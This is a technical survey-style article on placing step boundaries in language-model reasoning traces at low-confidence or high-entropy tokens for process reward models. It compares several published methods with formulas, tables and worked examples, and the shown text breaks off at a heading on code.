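# Splitting reasoning traces into steps at points of low model confidence

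## Reasoning steps, process reward models and next-token confidence

Large language models usually write out their working on a hard problem before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that scores the trace one step at a time, so its builders have to decide where each step ends. Most end a step at a new line or at the end of a sentence. Since 2025, several groups have tried placing the boundaries where the first model gave low probabilities to its own words as it wrote.

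Splitting a trace at points of low confidence needs no labels, because the model already computes token probabilities as it generates the text. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) places step boundaries automatically in this way, but scoring the steps to train a reward model still requires problems with known final answers or, for programming problems, test cases.

The choice of boundary affects more than one kind of model. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PRMs as central to test-time scaling (using more computation while a model answers) and to fine-grained credit assignment (deciding during training which parts of a trace to reward).

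### Confidence and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. A sampling procedure draws one token from this distribution and appends it, and the process repeats. In this literature, the model that writes the reasoning trace is called the policy.

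Token confidence is a single probability from that distribution. Liu and colleagues cut their traces by the probability of the token that the policy actually emitted; other methods take the probability of the top candidate, whether or not the sampler drew it. Token entropy instead measures how widely the probability spreads over all the candidates:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means that one token has all the probability.

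Suppose a trace has reached "Since x² = 9, x =" and the policy gives 0.5 to "3", 0.25 to "±", and 0.125 each to "−" and "either". The entropy is 1.21 nats, not far below the 1.39 that four equally likely candidates would give. The confidence of the emitted token is 0.5 if the sampler draws "3" and 0.125 if it draws "−", but the entropy is the same in both cases. At another position, where the policy gives 0.97 to one token and 0.01 to each of three others, the entropy is only 0.17 nats.

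People often compute entropy from only the most likely next tokens. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the top 20 and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which caps the entropy at about 3 nats.

Neither number depends on what the candidates mean. If the four continuations above were "so", "thus", "hence" and "then", with the same probabilities, the entropy would still be 1.21 nats. The original continuations may take the solution in different directions, but it would very likely go in the same direction after any of these four words. Much of the disagreement over confidence-based steps is about how often low confidence reflects only a choice of wording like this.

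### Scoring a solution, scoring a step

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the finished solution. It is trained on solutions marked right or wrong, usually by an automatic check of the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the score of step $x_t$ as $p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, where $q$ is the question and $x_{1:t-1}$ are the earlier steps. The PRM's input therefore ends where the step ends, so moving that boundary changes the text the PRM scores.

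Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared a PRM with an ORM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). After the last token of each step, their PRM predicts whether the step is correct. They sampled N solutions to each problem, kept the one that the reward model scored highest (Best-of-N), and counted how often its answer was right. On questions from recent science exams and mathematics contests, with N = 100, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM's 63.8%, and the most common answer 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the gap is hard to interpret alone, but step-level supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

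Best-of-N, the usual test of a PRM, measures how well the PRM ranks whole solutions. It requires combining the step scores into one score per solution (Lightman and colleagues multiply them). A PRM could rank solutions well without pinpointing which step went wrong, so best-of-N tests the step scores only indirectly.

### Labels from rollouts

Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Few groups can afford that. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, showed how to do without human labels. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate this potential by trial:

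1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution already divided into steps.
2. Cut the solution off at the end of a step and have a model finish it N times. Each completion is a rollout.
3. Compare the final answers of the rollouts with the known answer.
4. Label the step, then repeat from the end of the next one.

The hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach it. If two of eight succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and trained on the hard labels, mostly because a yes-or-no target fits an ordinary language-model training pipeline. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model writing the solutions, their PRM scored 44.5% in Best-of-N with 256 candidates on a 500-problem sample of MATH, a set of competition problems, while an ORM scored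 40.4%. The PRM's lead was smaller on the easier school problems of GSM8K, at 93.2% against 91.8%.

Both labels reflect the value of a prefix, $V$, which is the probability that the policy reaches the right answer when it continues from that partial solution. The soft label estimates $V$ directly. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) likewise describes labelling steps by rollouts as essentially training a value model. Strictly, the estimate is of $V$ for the model that writes the rollouts, which in *Math-Shepherd* was a separate 7-billion-parameter model rather than the one that wrote the solutions.

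The hard label distorts $V$. With $N$ independent rollouts, it equals 1 with probability $1-(1-V)^N$. For $N = 8$, a prefix with $V = 0.1$ gets a positive label 57% of the time, and one with $V = 0.3$ gets one 94% of the time. A mistake that lowers $V$ from 0.9 to 0.3 will therefore usually leave the hard label at 1. The soft label is right on average but noisy. Near $V = 0.5$, its standard deviation is about 0.18 with eight rollouts. *ExpRL* (2026) samples 32 per prefix to check another model's step scores, which still leaves a standard deviation of about 0.09.

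A step's contribution is the change in $V$ across it:

$$\Delta V_k = V_k - V_{k-1}$$

where $V_k$ is the value after step $k$ and $V_0$ the value of the bare question. Over a whole trace these contributions add up to $V$ at the end minus $V$ at the start, wherever the boundaries are. So a segmentation cannot create or destroy credit. It only divides a fixed total, and it can divide it badly. Say a solution stands at $V = 0.5$, a good choice of method raises it to 0.8, and an arithmetic slip brings it back to 0.5. A boundary between the two gives contributions of +0.3 and −0.3. If both fall inside one step, that step's contribution is zero, the same as for a step that merely restates the question.

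$V$ depends on the policy as much as on the mathematics. If the policy nearly always corrects a certain mistake, that mistake hardly lowers $V$.

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so some recent methods use a measure similar to $\Delta V$ that takes less. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" after each step and measures how much the step raised the log-probability of the known answer. When an AI judge chose the more critical step in pairs taken from correct solutions, it chose the one with the larger gain more often than chance would predict. This method also needs the answer in advance.

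### Newlines and sentence ends

Newlines became the default step boundary partly because they made the data easy to handle. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line, which they said was to make parsing easier. Lines matched steps in their data because of this fine-tuning.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits traces at blank lines because today's reasoning models separate their thoughts that way without special training. This rule also takes little computation and works on text from any model, including those whose token probabilities are not public. *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on what a reasoning step is, but reports that paragraph breaks are the most widely adopted definition. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Jury* that the vast majority of work splits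 at every double newline. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) knew of the confidence-based alternative but used newlines and sentence ends in *PDCR*, for simplicity and for a fair comparison with earlier work. In *ETR*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) split traces at blank lines even though their training reward is based on entropy.

Wang, Singh and colleagues, who split traces at blank lines, note that a blank line can fall inside a code snippet, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, and that some models use single newlines or few line breaks. They accept a blank line as a step boundary only after sentence-ending punctuation.

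Step size is a worse problem, since the same rule gives very different steps on different models. In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) split traces at blank lines and got about 16 steps of 77 tokens each from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of similar size that reasons at much greater length, gave a median of 174 steps per trace, with a median length of 22 tokens, and one trace had 447 steps. In about 29% of cases, the model they used to annotate the steps reached its length limit and the trace yielded no step-level signal, so they merged short neighbouring steps until each trace had at most 50.

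A common fix is to merge some of the steps produced by splitting at blank lines. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* merges steps to keep a trace to at most 100, and *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) joins paragraphs based on their length and a rough guess at their role, such as calculation or verification. The resulting steps depend nearly as much on the merging rule as on the blank lines.

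Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model's formatting changes during training. *ExpRL* splits traces at "###" headings, which at least 98% of the starting model's responses contained. After training with step rewards and a length limit, many responses had one heading or none. A run on a related model without the length limit kept a much broader spread of heading counts, so the limit was probably the main cause. In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a trace without valid step markers gets no step reward, however good its reasoning.

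Wei and colleagues split existing traces at blank lines when they analyse them, but in reinforcement learning they switch to fixed chunks of 50 tokens, because a policy that is still exploring may format its text irregularly. Fixed chunks don't depend on formatting, but they also ignore content, so a chunk can end halfway through an equation.

Even where the formatting is regular, a paragraph may not be a unit of reasoning. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at blank lines because these tend to coincide with natural breaks in meaning. Still, some of the resulting steps contribute nothing to the answer. Zhou and colleagues had an AI model mark which earlier steps each step drew on, then traced credit back from the final answer along those links. About 13% of the steps from the mathematics model and 27% of those from the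 long-reasoning model received no credit. A paragraph can also contain several steps, as when a model chooses a method, carries it out and discards one of two roots, all in the same paragraph.

One approach is to have a model judge where a step ends. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) first splits the trace at sentence ends and line breaks, then asks a model after each fragment whether the step is complete. This lets paragraphs that belong to the same step stay together, but it cannot separate two choices inside one sentence, because a step can end only at a sentence end or line break.

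A confidence-based rule can cut anywhere, including inside a formula. Liu and colleagues report that the policy's confidence is particularly high at line breaks, and they take this as evidence that newline steps end where little is being decided. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle where to cut, because a PRM may well judge a finished line more easily than half an equation. *TRACES* objects to confidence-based cutting because it often splits equations and needs access to the model's internals.

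Whether boundaries at points of low confidence make step scores more informative depends on whether the choice of token there changes $V$. If that choice often decides whether the solution succeeds, a boundary beside the token isolates a large contribution that splitting at newlines would have averaged away. But the boundary adds a step and no information if the policy was only choosing between "so" and "thus".

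## Signals and rules that turn confidence into step boundaries

A method that places step boundaries by confidence needs a confidence score for every token and a rule for which scores mark a boundary. Published methods differ enough on both that one could split a short trace into two steps and another could split the same trace into ten.

The idea of placing boundaries where the next symbol is hard to predict is older than language models. In *From Phoneme to Morpheme* (1955), the linguist Zellig Harris counted how many different sounds could follow each opening stretch of an utterance. The count tends to fall inside a meaningful unit and jump at its end, so he placed boundaries at the peaks. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar rule to raw bytes, starting a new group where a small language model's entropy for the next byte is high. Splitting reasoning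 traces by confidence also assumes that the unpredictable symbol affects whether the answer is right, which neither of these methods requires.

### What to measure

The possible signals are the probability of the emitted token, the probability of the most likely token, and the entropy of the next-token distribution. Only the first depends on which token is sampled.

Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 at some position. The top candidate's confidence is 0.97 and the entropy is 0.15 nats, so a rule that uses either number will not place a step boundary there. But about once in fifty times, the sampler will draw the second token. The emitted token's probability is then 0.02, and a rule that uses it will place a boundary.

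Top-candidate confidence and entropy can disagree too, because the top candidate's probability carries no information about how the rest is divided.

| Policy's distribution | Emitted token | Top candidate | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01; sampler draws the second | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Two candidates at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Four candidates at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
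| One at 0.8, two hundred at 0.001; sampler draws the favourite | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.56 |

The even two-way choice has lower top-candidate confidence than the position with one favourite and a long tail, but it also has much lower entropy, so it is more uncertain by the first measure and much less uncertain by the second.

There is a good argument for the emitted token's probability. Call it $p$, and let $V_{\text{other}}$ be the average value after the tokens that the sampler could have drawn instead. The value before the draw is an average over all the candidates, so

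$$V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}} = (1-p)\,(V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{other}})$$

Values lie between 0 and 1, so the change in $V$ cannot exceed $1-p$. A token with probability 0.97 can change $V$ by at most 0.03, while one with probability 0.02 can change it by up to 0.98, though it may not change it at all. An entropy rule therefore misses the low-probability token sampled in the first row of the table, which could lower $V$ more than any other case there.

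The same limit holds for a run of tokens, with $p$ as the product of their probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.36, so $V$ can move by up to 0.64 across them. A rule that tests each token separately cannot detect this because no single token has a low probability.

Entropy is available before the sampler draws a token, so a method can use it to decide where to branch a search.

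### Cutting at a threshold

To build AdaptiveStep's training data, Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Sample 30 solutions to each training problem and remove duplicates.
2. Record the probability that the policy gave to each emitted token.
3. Pool these probabilities over the whole dataset and find the value τ below which 2% of them lie.
4. Put a boundary at every token below τ, and one at the end of each solution.

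A quota of 2% implies an average step of about 50 tokens, and the published counts are close to that. Solutions from a Mistral-based policy contain 1.517 million low-confidence tokens out of 78 million, or one in 51. The rate is one in 57 for a Llama-based policy and one in 73 for Python solutions. These are averages over a dataset, and step length varies between solutions because τ is the same for all of them. A solution with no token below τ counts as a single step, while one with many low-confidence tokens may be split into dozens.

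Liu and colleagues take the 2% from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which they cite for a finding that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. This analogy gives no reason to prefer 2% to 1% or 5% for a language model.

Conference slides by Liu and colleagues show the rule applied, with τ at 55.7%, to a problem that asks how much more a student spends on piano lessons than on clarinet lessons in a year. The boundaries fall at the "5" in "28 * 5" (40.6%), at "music" in "260 on music lessons" (47.9%) and at the final answer (39.2%). Two line breaks, at 65.7% and 83.3%, are above the threshold and get no boundary, though a somewhat larger quota might have included the lower one. The solution wrongly adds the two weekly costs instead of finding their difference, and the slide marks no low-confidence token at the plus sign.

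The quota counts emitted tokens, so it is sensitive to rare draws. If candidates other than the favourite had a combined probability of 3% at nine in ten positions, draws of those candidates would make up 2.7% of all tokens and could fill the quota by themselves. The policy behind the slides must have given them less probability than that, or τ would have been far lower.

When the trained PRM guides generation, Liu and colleagues use the top candidate's probability instead of the drawn token's, because no token has been drawn yet. They call the PRM wherever that probability is below τ. The drawn token can never be more probable than the top candidate, so this condition is stricter for the same τ. For example, drawing a token with probability 0.02 when the top candidate has probability 0.97 creates a boundary in the training data, but the same distribution would not trigger a PRM call during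 generation.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use an entropy threshold, and they set it directly instead of deriving it from a quota. Their method, EDU-PRM, places boundaries while the policy is still writing:

1. Compute the entropy at each position, leaving out a list of structural symbols such as opening brackets.
2. While the entropy stays at or below 1.0, append the top candidate.
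3. Where it exceeds 1.0, fork: continue once with the top candidate and once with the second.
4. Treat the text between one fork and the next as a step.

If entropy is measured in nats, a threshold of 1.0 corresponds to about 2.7 equally likely candidates (e^1.0). Two candidates can produce an entropy of at most 0.69, which happens when they are equally likely. So a policy that splits its probability evenly between adding and subtracting makes no boundary, while four equally likely connectives have an entropy of 1.39 and make one. This is the opposite of what a method meant to find logical turning points should do. Real choices of method are rarely so clean, since each option can start with several different words, but the threshold still favours positions with many possible wordings over positions with two possible directions.

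Cao and colleagues tried entropy thresholds from 0.8 to 2.4 and chose 1.0 as a balance between fine steps and a manageable search. Their formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Nats are more likely than bits, because numerical libraries use natural logarithms by default. In nats, the thresholds they tried correspond to between 2.2 and 11 equally likely candidates. In bits, an even choice between two candidates would have an entropy of exactly 1.0, and a small probability on a third would raise it above the chosen threshold.

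Not placing boundaries at symbols avoids splits that reflect only formatting. It can also miss a real choice, because an opening bracket may start a factorised expression that the policy could have written in expanded form.

With a fixed entropy threshold, step length depends on how often the policy's entropy exceeds the threshold on the given problems, so it isn't set in advance.

### Ranking the tokens of one trace

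Another approach is to compare tokens only with others in the same trace. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in SAPO, a reinforcement learning method tested on problems with images as well as text. SAPO ranks a trace's tokens by entropy, puts a boundary at each of the top 30%, and always adds one at the last token.

Choosing 30% of tokens as boundaries makes the average step about 3.3 tokens long. If those tokens were scattered at random, 30% of the steps would be a single token and about half would have at most two. Gao and colleagues describe their segments as coherent reasoning steps, but most equations are longer than three tokens. They tried other percentages and found that 30% gave the best accuracy, which is some support for the setting but doesn't show that it finds steps in the ordinary sense.

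A quota of boundaries for each trace also doesn't account for how uncertain the trace is overall. If the quota is 30% of tokens but the policy had low confidence at only 10%, two-thirds of the boundaries fall where its confidence was very high.

At the other extreme, *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026), also a reinforcement learning method, splits a trace at the five highest entropy peaks that are at least ten tokens apart. That gives at most six steps, however long the trace is. Steps therefore average at least 100 tokens in a 600-token trace, and at least 341 in a trace at the paper's 2,048-token limit.

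The description leaves open what happens when peaks crowd together, and the pseudocode settles it in a slightly surprising way:

1. Take the five tokens with the highest entropy, wherever they are.
2. Go through them from left to right and drop any that is fewer than ten tokens after the last one kept.
3. Drop any that is fewer than ten tokens from the start.
4. Cut before each remaining token.

The procedure doesn't replace discarded peaks, so a trace whose five highest entropies are close together may have one boundary or none. When two peaks are too close, the procedure keeps the earlier one even if the later one is higher.

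### Spreading the uncertainty over the steps

In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) place a boundary after a fixed number of uncertain tokens rather than at each one. They call every emitted token with a probability below 0.9 a cutpoint, and they usually place a boundary at every fifth cutpoint.

The aim is to save rollouts. The method, SPO, estimates $V$ at each boundary from nine rollouts. If the policy was nearly certain of every token between two boundaries, the two estimates will be about the same and the rollouts are wasted. Guo and colleagues therefore look for the segmentation that minimises the sum of the squared cutpoint counts across segments. Splitting ten cutpoints between two segments gives 50 if each has five and 68 if one has eight and the other two, so the best solution spreads them evenly.

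If a share $f$ of the tokens are cutpoints, placing a boundary at every fifth cutpoint makes the average step $5/f$ tokens long, or 50 tokens when $f$ is 10%. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, the rule produced fewer than three steps per solution on average. For long traces, Guo and colleagues cut at fixed lengths instead of using confidence, with steps of 600 tokens in one experiment. They argue that a stretch that long will almost always contain some uncertain tokens.

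*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) first splits the trace at newlines or similar markers, then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until the number of segments falls to a set maximum. Confidence therefore only determines which of the initial boundaries remain.

They chose this hybrid because cuts based purely on entropy or probability can fall into what they call "the trap of synonyms", where interchangeable words such as "so" and "thus" raise entropy and can cause a cut mid-sentence. Starting from newlines prevents those cuts, but the words still affect merging, because a line full of them has high entropy and is less likely to be merged.

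How much the entropy matters depends on the maximum number of segments. Ielanskyi and colleagues used a maximum of 40 to analyse traces of up to about 8,200 tokens, which may leave many segments to merge. In one training run, they allowed 120 segments for at most 1,024 tokens. A trace would exceed that limit only if its segments averaged fewer than nine tokens, so the boundaries in that run were probably close to a plain split at the markers.

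### One trace, four segmentations

Consider a made-up problem. A shirt costs $40, the shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax, and the question is the final price. The right answer is $33. A policy writes the following, with ↵ for a line break:

We take 25% off: 40 − 10 = 20. ↵ Then add tax: 20 + 2 = 22. ↵ So the price is 22.

Counting each word, number and symbol as a token, the trace has 30 tokens. The mistake is the first "20", which should be 30. Suppose the policy had given 0.97 to "30" and 0.02 to "20", and the sampler drew the unlikely one. The uncertain tokens have these values:

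| Token | Emitted probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| We | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| take | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| off | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| − | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 20 (the mistake) | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Then | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| add | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| tax | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| So | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| price | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Every other token has a probability of at least 0.98 and an entropy of at most 0.10. Slashes mark the boundaries:

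| Rule | Steps |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: emitted probability below 0.557 | We / take 25% off: 40 − / 10 = 20 / . ↵ Then / add tax: 20 + 2 = 22. ↵ So the price is 22. |
| Cao and colleagues: entropy above 1.0 | We take 25% off: 40 − 10 = 20. ↵ / Then add tax: 20 + 2 = 22. ↵ / So the price is 22. |
| Gao and colleagues: top 30% by entropy | We / take / 25% off / : 40 − / 10 = 20. ↵ Then / add / tax / : 20 + 2 = 22. ↵ So / the price / is 22. |
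| Guo and colleagues: every fifth token below 0.9 | We take 25% off: 40 − 10 = 20. ↵ Then / add tax: 20 + 2 = 22. ↵ So the price is 22. |

Only the AdaptiveStep rule puts a boundary at the mistake. Its other internal boundaries are less useful. Those at "We" and "Then" mark choices of wording, and the one at the minus sign marks a choice between subtracting 10 and multiplying by 0.75, either of which works.

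The entropy threshold reproduces the three lines because the policy's entropy is highest at the start of each line. PRPO's pseudocode gives the same three steps. It finds five peaks, at "We", "take", "Then", "So" and "price", and the spacing rule removes all but "Then" and "So". RREDCoT starts from the three lines and, with a maximum of 40, has nothing to merge. The numbers are invented, so this example shows only that a confidence-based rule can place boundaries where a newline rule would.

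EDU-PRM's own sampling would not have produced this mistake, because it takes the top candidate everywhere except at forks. This avoids unlucky draws, but it also leaves few of them in the training data.

### Which side of the boundary the uncertain token is on

In the table, the AdaptiveStep boundaries come after the uncertain token, but Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about this placement. They describe a low-confidence position as a possible starting point for a new step, then define steps so that each ends with a low-confidence token.

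Moving the boundary by one token changes what the PRM has to score, because the PRM reads only the text up to the boundary. In the earlier example with the mistaken "20", $V$ might be 0.9 after "30" and 0.05 after any wrong number. With the boundary before the number, the PRM reads "40 − 10 =" and the correct score is 0.87, an average over the numbers that could come next. The correct score drops to 0.05 if the boundary comes after the number, because the PRM then reads "40 − 10 = 20". The training labels also differ. Rollouts that start before the number sample it again, so with eight rollouts the hard label is almost always 1. When they start after it, they all contain the mistake, and the hard label is 1 only 34% of the time.

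If the boundary comes before the number, the mistake still shows up in the PRM's next score. But that score also covers everything up to the next uncertain token, which in AdaptiveStep is about 50 tokens later.

The way AdaptiveStep is used in generation suggests that the uncertain token ends the step. To choose among the policy's top candidate tokens, the PRM scores the text so far with each candidate appended, so its input ends in an uncertain token. If steps also ended in uncertain tokens, the PRM would be trained on prefixes of the same form.

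Other methods differ on whether the high-entropy token ends one segment or starts the next. In Gao and colleagues' notation, it ends its segment, so their value model's next estimate takes that token into account. Ding and colleagues start the next segment with it, and in Cao and colleagues' search, a branch starts with the token chosen at the fork. Guo and colleagues give an example where the policy multiplies the price of a maple tree by 600, the number of pine trees, instead of 24. The policy had low confidence in the digit 6, and the boundary falls directly before it, so the estimate of $V$ there comes from rollouts that could still produce the right number.

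Whether to split before or after a low-confidence token depends on the token. It makes sense to end a step with a number that completes an equation. A connective such as "Then" belongs with what follows, and leaving it at the end of a step may confuse a PRM trained on whole sentences.

### Dependence on the model, the temperature and the tokenizer

Unlike newlines, low-confidence boundaries depend on the model as well as the text, so another model may place them elsewhere in the same trace. A quota partly corrects for this dependence on the model, since Liu and colleagues can set a separate τ for each policy and keep the number of steps roughly constant. A fixed threshold gives a more confident model fewer and longer steps.

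This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes during the run. If training makes it more confident, fewer tokens fall below 0.9 and SPO's steps grow longer. Rules that rank tokens within a trace keep the number of steps up, but their boundaries may depend on smaller and smaller differences in confidence. Ding and colleagues respond to this objection by citing earlier experiments in which high-entropy tokens generally rose in entropy during training while the others stayed fairly steady, which should make the peaks easier to find. That is reassuring for runs that behave the same way, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the standard algorithm PPO drove the policy's entropy close to zero early in training.

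Temperature is the sampler setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Lowering it from 1 to 0.6 changes the 0.97/0.02/0.01 distribution to roughly 0.998/0.0015/0.0005, so the chance of the unlucky draw drops from one in 50 to about one in 650. For the four continuations of "x =" in the earlier example, entropy falls from 1.21 nats to 0.96, so a threshold of 1.0 creates a boundary at temperature 1 but not at 0.6. Anyone reproducing a threshold therefore needs to know whether the probabilities were recorded before or after temperature was applied.

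Samplers often discard unlikely candidates too. In their GSM8K experiments, Guo and colleagues sample with a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If the top candidate has a probability of 0.9 or more, the sampler can draw nothing else, so the unlucky draw at 0.02 cannot occur. At a threshold of 0.9, the emitted token is therefore a cutpoint exactly when the top candidate is below 0.9, and the two signals always agree.

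The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, can create or remove boundaries even when the policy's probabilities for the text stay the same. Suppose that eight three-digit numbers are equally likely, with two possibilities for each digit. If the tokenizer treats the number as one token, that position has an entropy of 2.08 nats and makes a boundary under a threshold of 1.0 nats. If it splits the number into digits, each of the three positions has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and none makes a boundary. AdaptiveStep's rule, with τ at 0.557, gives one boundary for the single token and three in a row for the digits, two of them inside the number. Liu and colleagues found a few boundaries inside words and kept them because they thought more varied boundaries would help the PRM generalise.

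### When the probabilities are missing

These methods all require the policy's token probabilities, which anyone can obtain from a model with open weights. Providers of closed models may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, or for none. Some also return a summary instead of the reasoning trace, so users can't split the original trace into steps.

A truncated list of token probabilities still gives the top candidate's probability, and the emitted token's if the provider includes it, but it can make the entropy too low. Suppose one candidate has probability 0.8 and two hundred others have 0.001 each. The true entropy is 1.56 nats, but keeping only the top 20 and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.18, so a rule that places boundaries where entropy exceeds 1.0 would miss this one. The error is small when a few candidates hold nearly all the probability,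 so truncation mostly removes boundaries at positions with a long tail of alternatives.

If the text is available but the probabilities are not, an open model can process the finished trace in one pass and compute its own probability for each token. The boundaries then mark where the open model is unsure, rather than the policy that wrote the trace. A stronger policy may have assigned high probability to a token that the open model rates as unlikely, or the reverse.

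## Which words and symbols the boundaries fall on

Language models write most of a reasoning trace with near certainty. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the open-weight reasoning model Qwen3-8B the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians. They sampled at temperature 1 and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 nats at only 20%.

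An entropy below 0.01 nats means that the top candidate had a probability above 0.998. The other figure, 0.672, is slightly less than the 0.693 nats of an even choice between two candidates, so at least four in five tokens were more predictable than a coin toss. On traces like these, SAPO's 30% quota therefore includes some of the more predictable tokens, while a threshold of 1.0 nats selects fewer than one token in five.

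Reinforcement learning seems to leave this pattern mostly in place. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-14B base model and compared the 20% of positions with the highest entropy before and after training. The two sets shared 86.67% of their positions.

### Words with high average entropy

Wang, Yu and colleagues also averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages include "wait", "however", "thus", "because", "suppose" and "define". The tokens with the lowest averages are often word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because different lines of reasoning often start there.

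"Wait" is rarely the only plausible next word, so it tends to appear where the probability is spread over several candidates. Its average uncertainty will therefore be high whether or not it leads to a new idea. The ranking also doesn't account for frequency, so it doesn't show what share of the uncertain positions are connectives.

Cao and colleagues ranked the words at the points where EDU-PRM branched by frequency, and found mostly function words such as "then" and "if", and connectives such as "thus" and "so". They take this as support for their view that high-entropy tokens are structural pivots. But they published word clouds without counts, and these words are common throughout mathematical prose. The method also skips symbols such as opening brackets, so more of the branches fall on words. It often branches near the start of a solution, so the clouds may partly reflect how solutions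 open. In the illustration of their search, the branching tokens are "is" and "on", which are hard to see as turning points in an argument.

### Boundaries per token in mathematical solutions

Liu and colleagues counted both tokens and boundaries by category, so a category's share of the boundaries can be divided by its share of the tokens. This adjustment is needed because if conjunctions make up a fifth of a text, random cuts will fall on them a fifth of the time. A ratio above 1 means that the policy had low confidence on tokens in that category more often than average.

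| Category | Mistral: tokens | Boundaries | Ratio | Llama: tokens | Boundaries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical formula | 3.85% | 21.03% | 5.5 | 3.70% | 20.24% | 5.5 |
| Conjunction | 20.51% | 29.00% | 1.4 | 20.99% | 23.48% | 1.1 |
| Verb | 6.41% | 5.34% | 0.8 | 6.17% | 5.24% | 0.8 |
| Noun | 15.38% | 11.01% | 0.7 | 14.82% | 7.35% | 0.5 |
| Newline | 3.85% | 2.70% | 0.7 | 2.47% | 6.69% | 2.7 |
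| Symbolic reasoning | 15.39% | 6.79% | 0.4 | 16.05% | 5.66% | 0.4 |
| Determiner | 7.69% | 2.64% | 0.3 | 7.40% | 2.99% | 0.4 |
| Punctuation | 26.92% | 4.61% | 0.2 | 28.40% | 14.91% | 0.5 |

For both policies, boundaries fall unusually often on formula tokens. In the Mistral data, about one formula token in nine is a boundary, compared with one token in 51 overall. This is the best evidence in the counts that AdaptiveStep's boundaries mark more than choices of wording.

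However, "symbolic reasoning" is also mathematics, and its ratio is only 0.4. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one short example of each: a sum inside a sentence about a team's points, and an equation in x. Together, the two categories make up 19% of the Mistral tokens and 28% of the boundaries, a ratio of 1.4, which is the same as for conjunctions. The figure of 5.5 therefore depends on how they divided mathematics into two categories.

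The conjunction category is also odd because it contains a fifth of all tokens, far more than conjunctions make up in ordinary English. The eight categories cover 100% of the tokens, but none is for prepositions, pronouns or adverbs, so "conjunction" probably includes many of these. The same categories cover only 83% of the boundaries in the Mistral data and 87% in the Llama data. The token counts also look rounded to whole millions, in which case the Mistral ratio for formulas could be anywhere from 4.7 to 6.6.

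The data for newlines conflict. The Mistral ratio of 0.7 fits Liu and colleagues' view that confidence is high at line breaks. But the Llama ratio is 2.7, meaning that policy had low confidence at newlines more often than at the average token. Even so, only about one Llama newline in 20 is a boundary. Both policies are therefore usually confident at line breaks, but low confidence is not always rarer there than at other tokens.

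The newline counts also exclude boundaries next to a line break. In the shirt problem, the policy had low confidence in "Then" and "So" at the start of a line, but not in the newline before them. Such a boundary counts as a conjunction, although a newline rule would cut only one token away. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

Newlines and punctuation together account for 7% of the boundaries in the Mistral data and 22% in the Llama data. So most AdaptiveStep boundaries don't fall on a mark that a fixed-delimiter rule could use, though some may be right next to one.

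### Code and its comments

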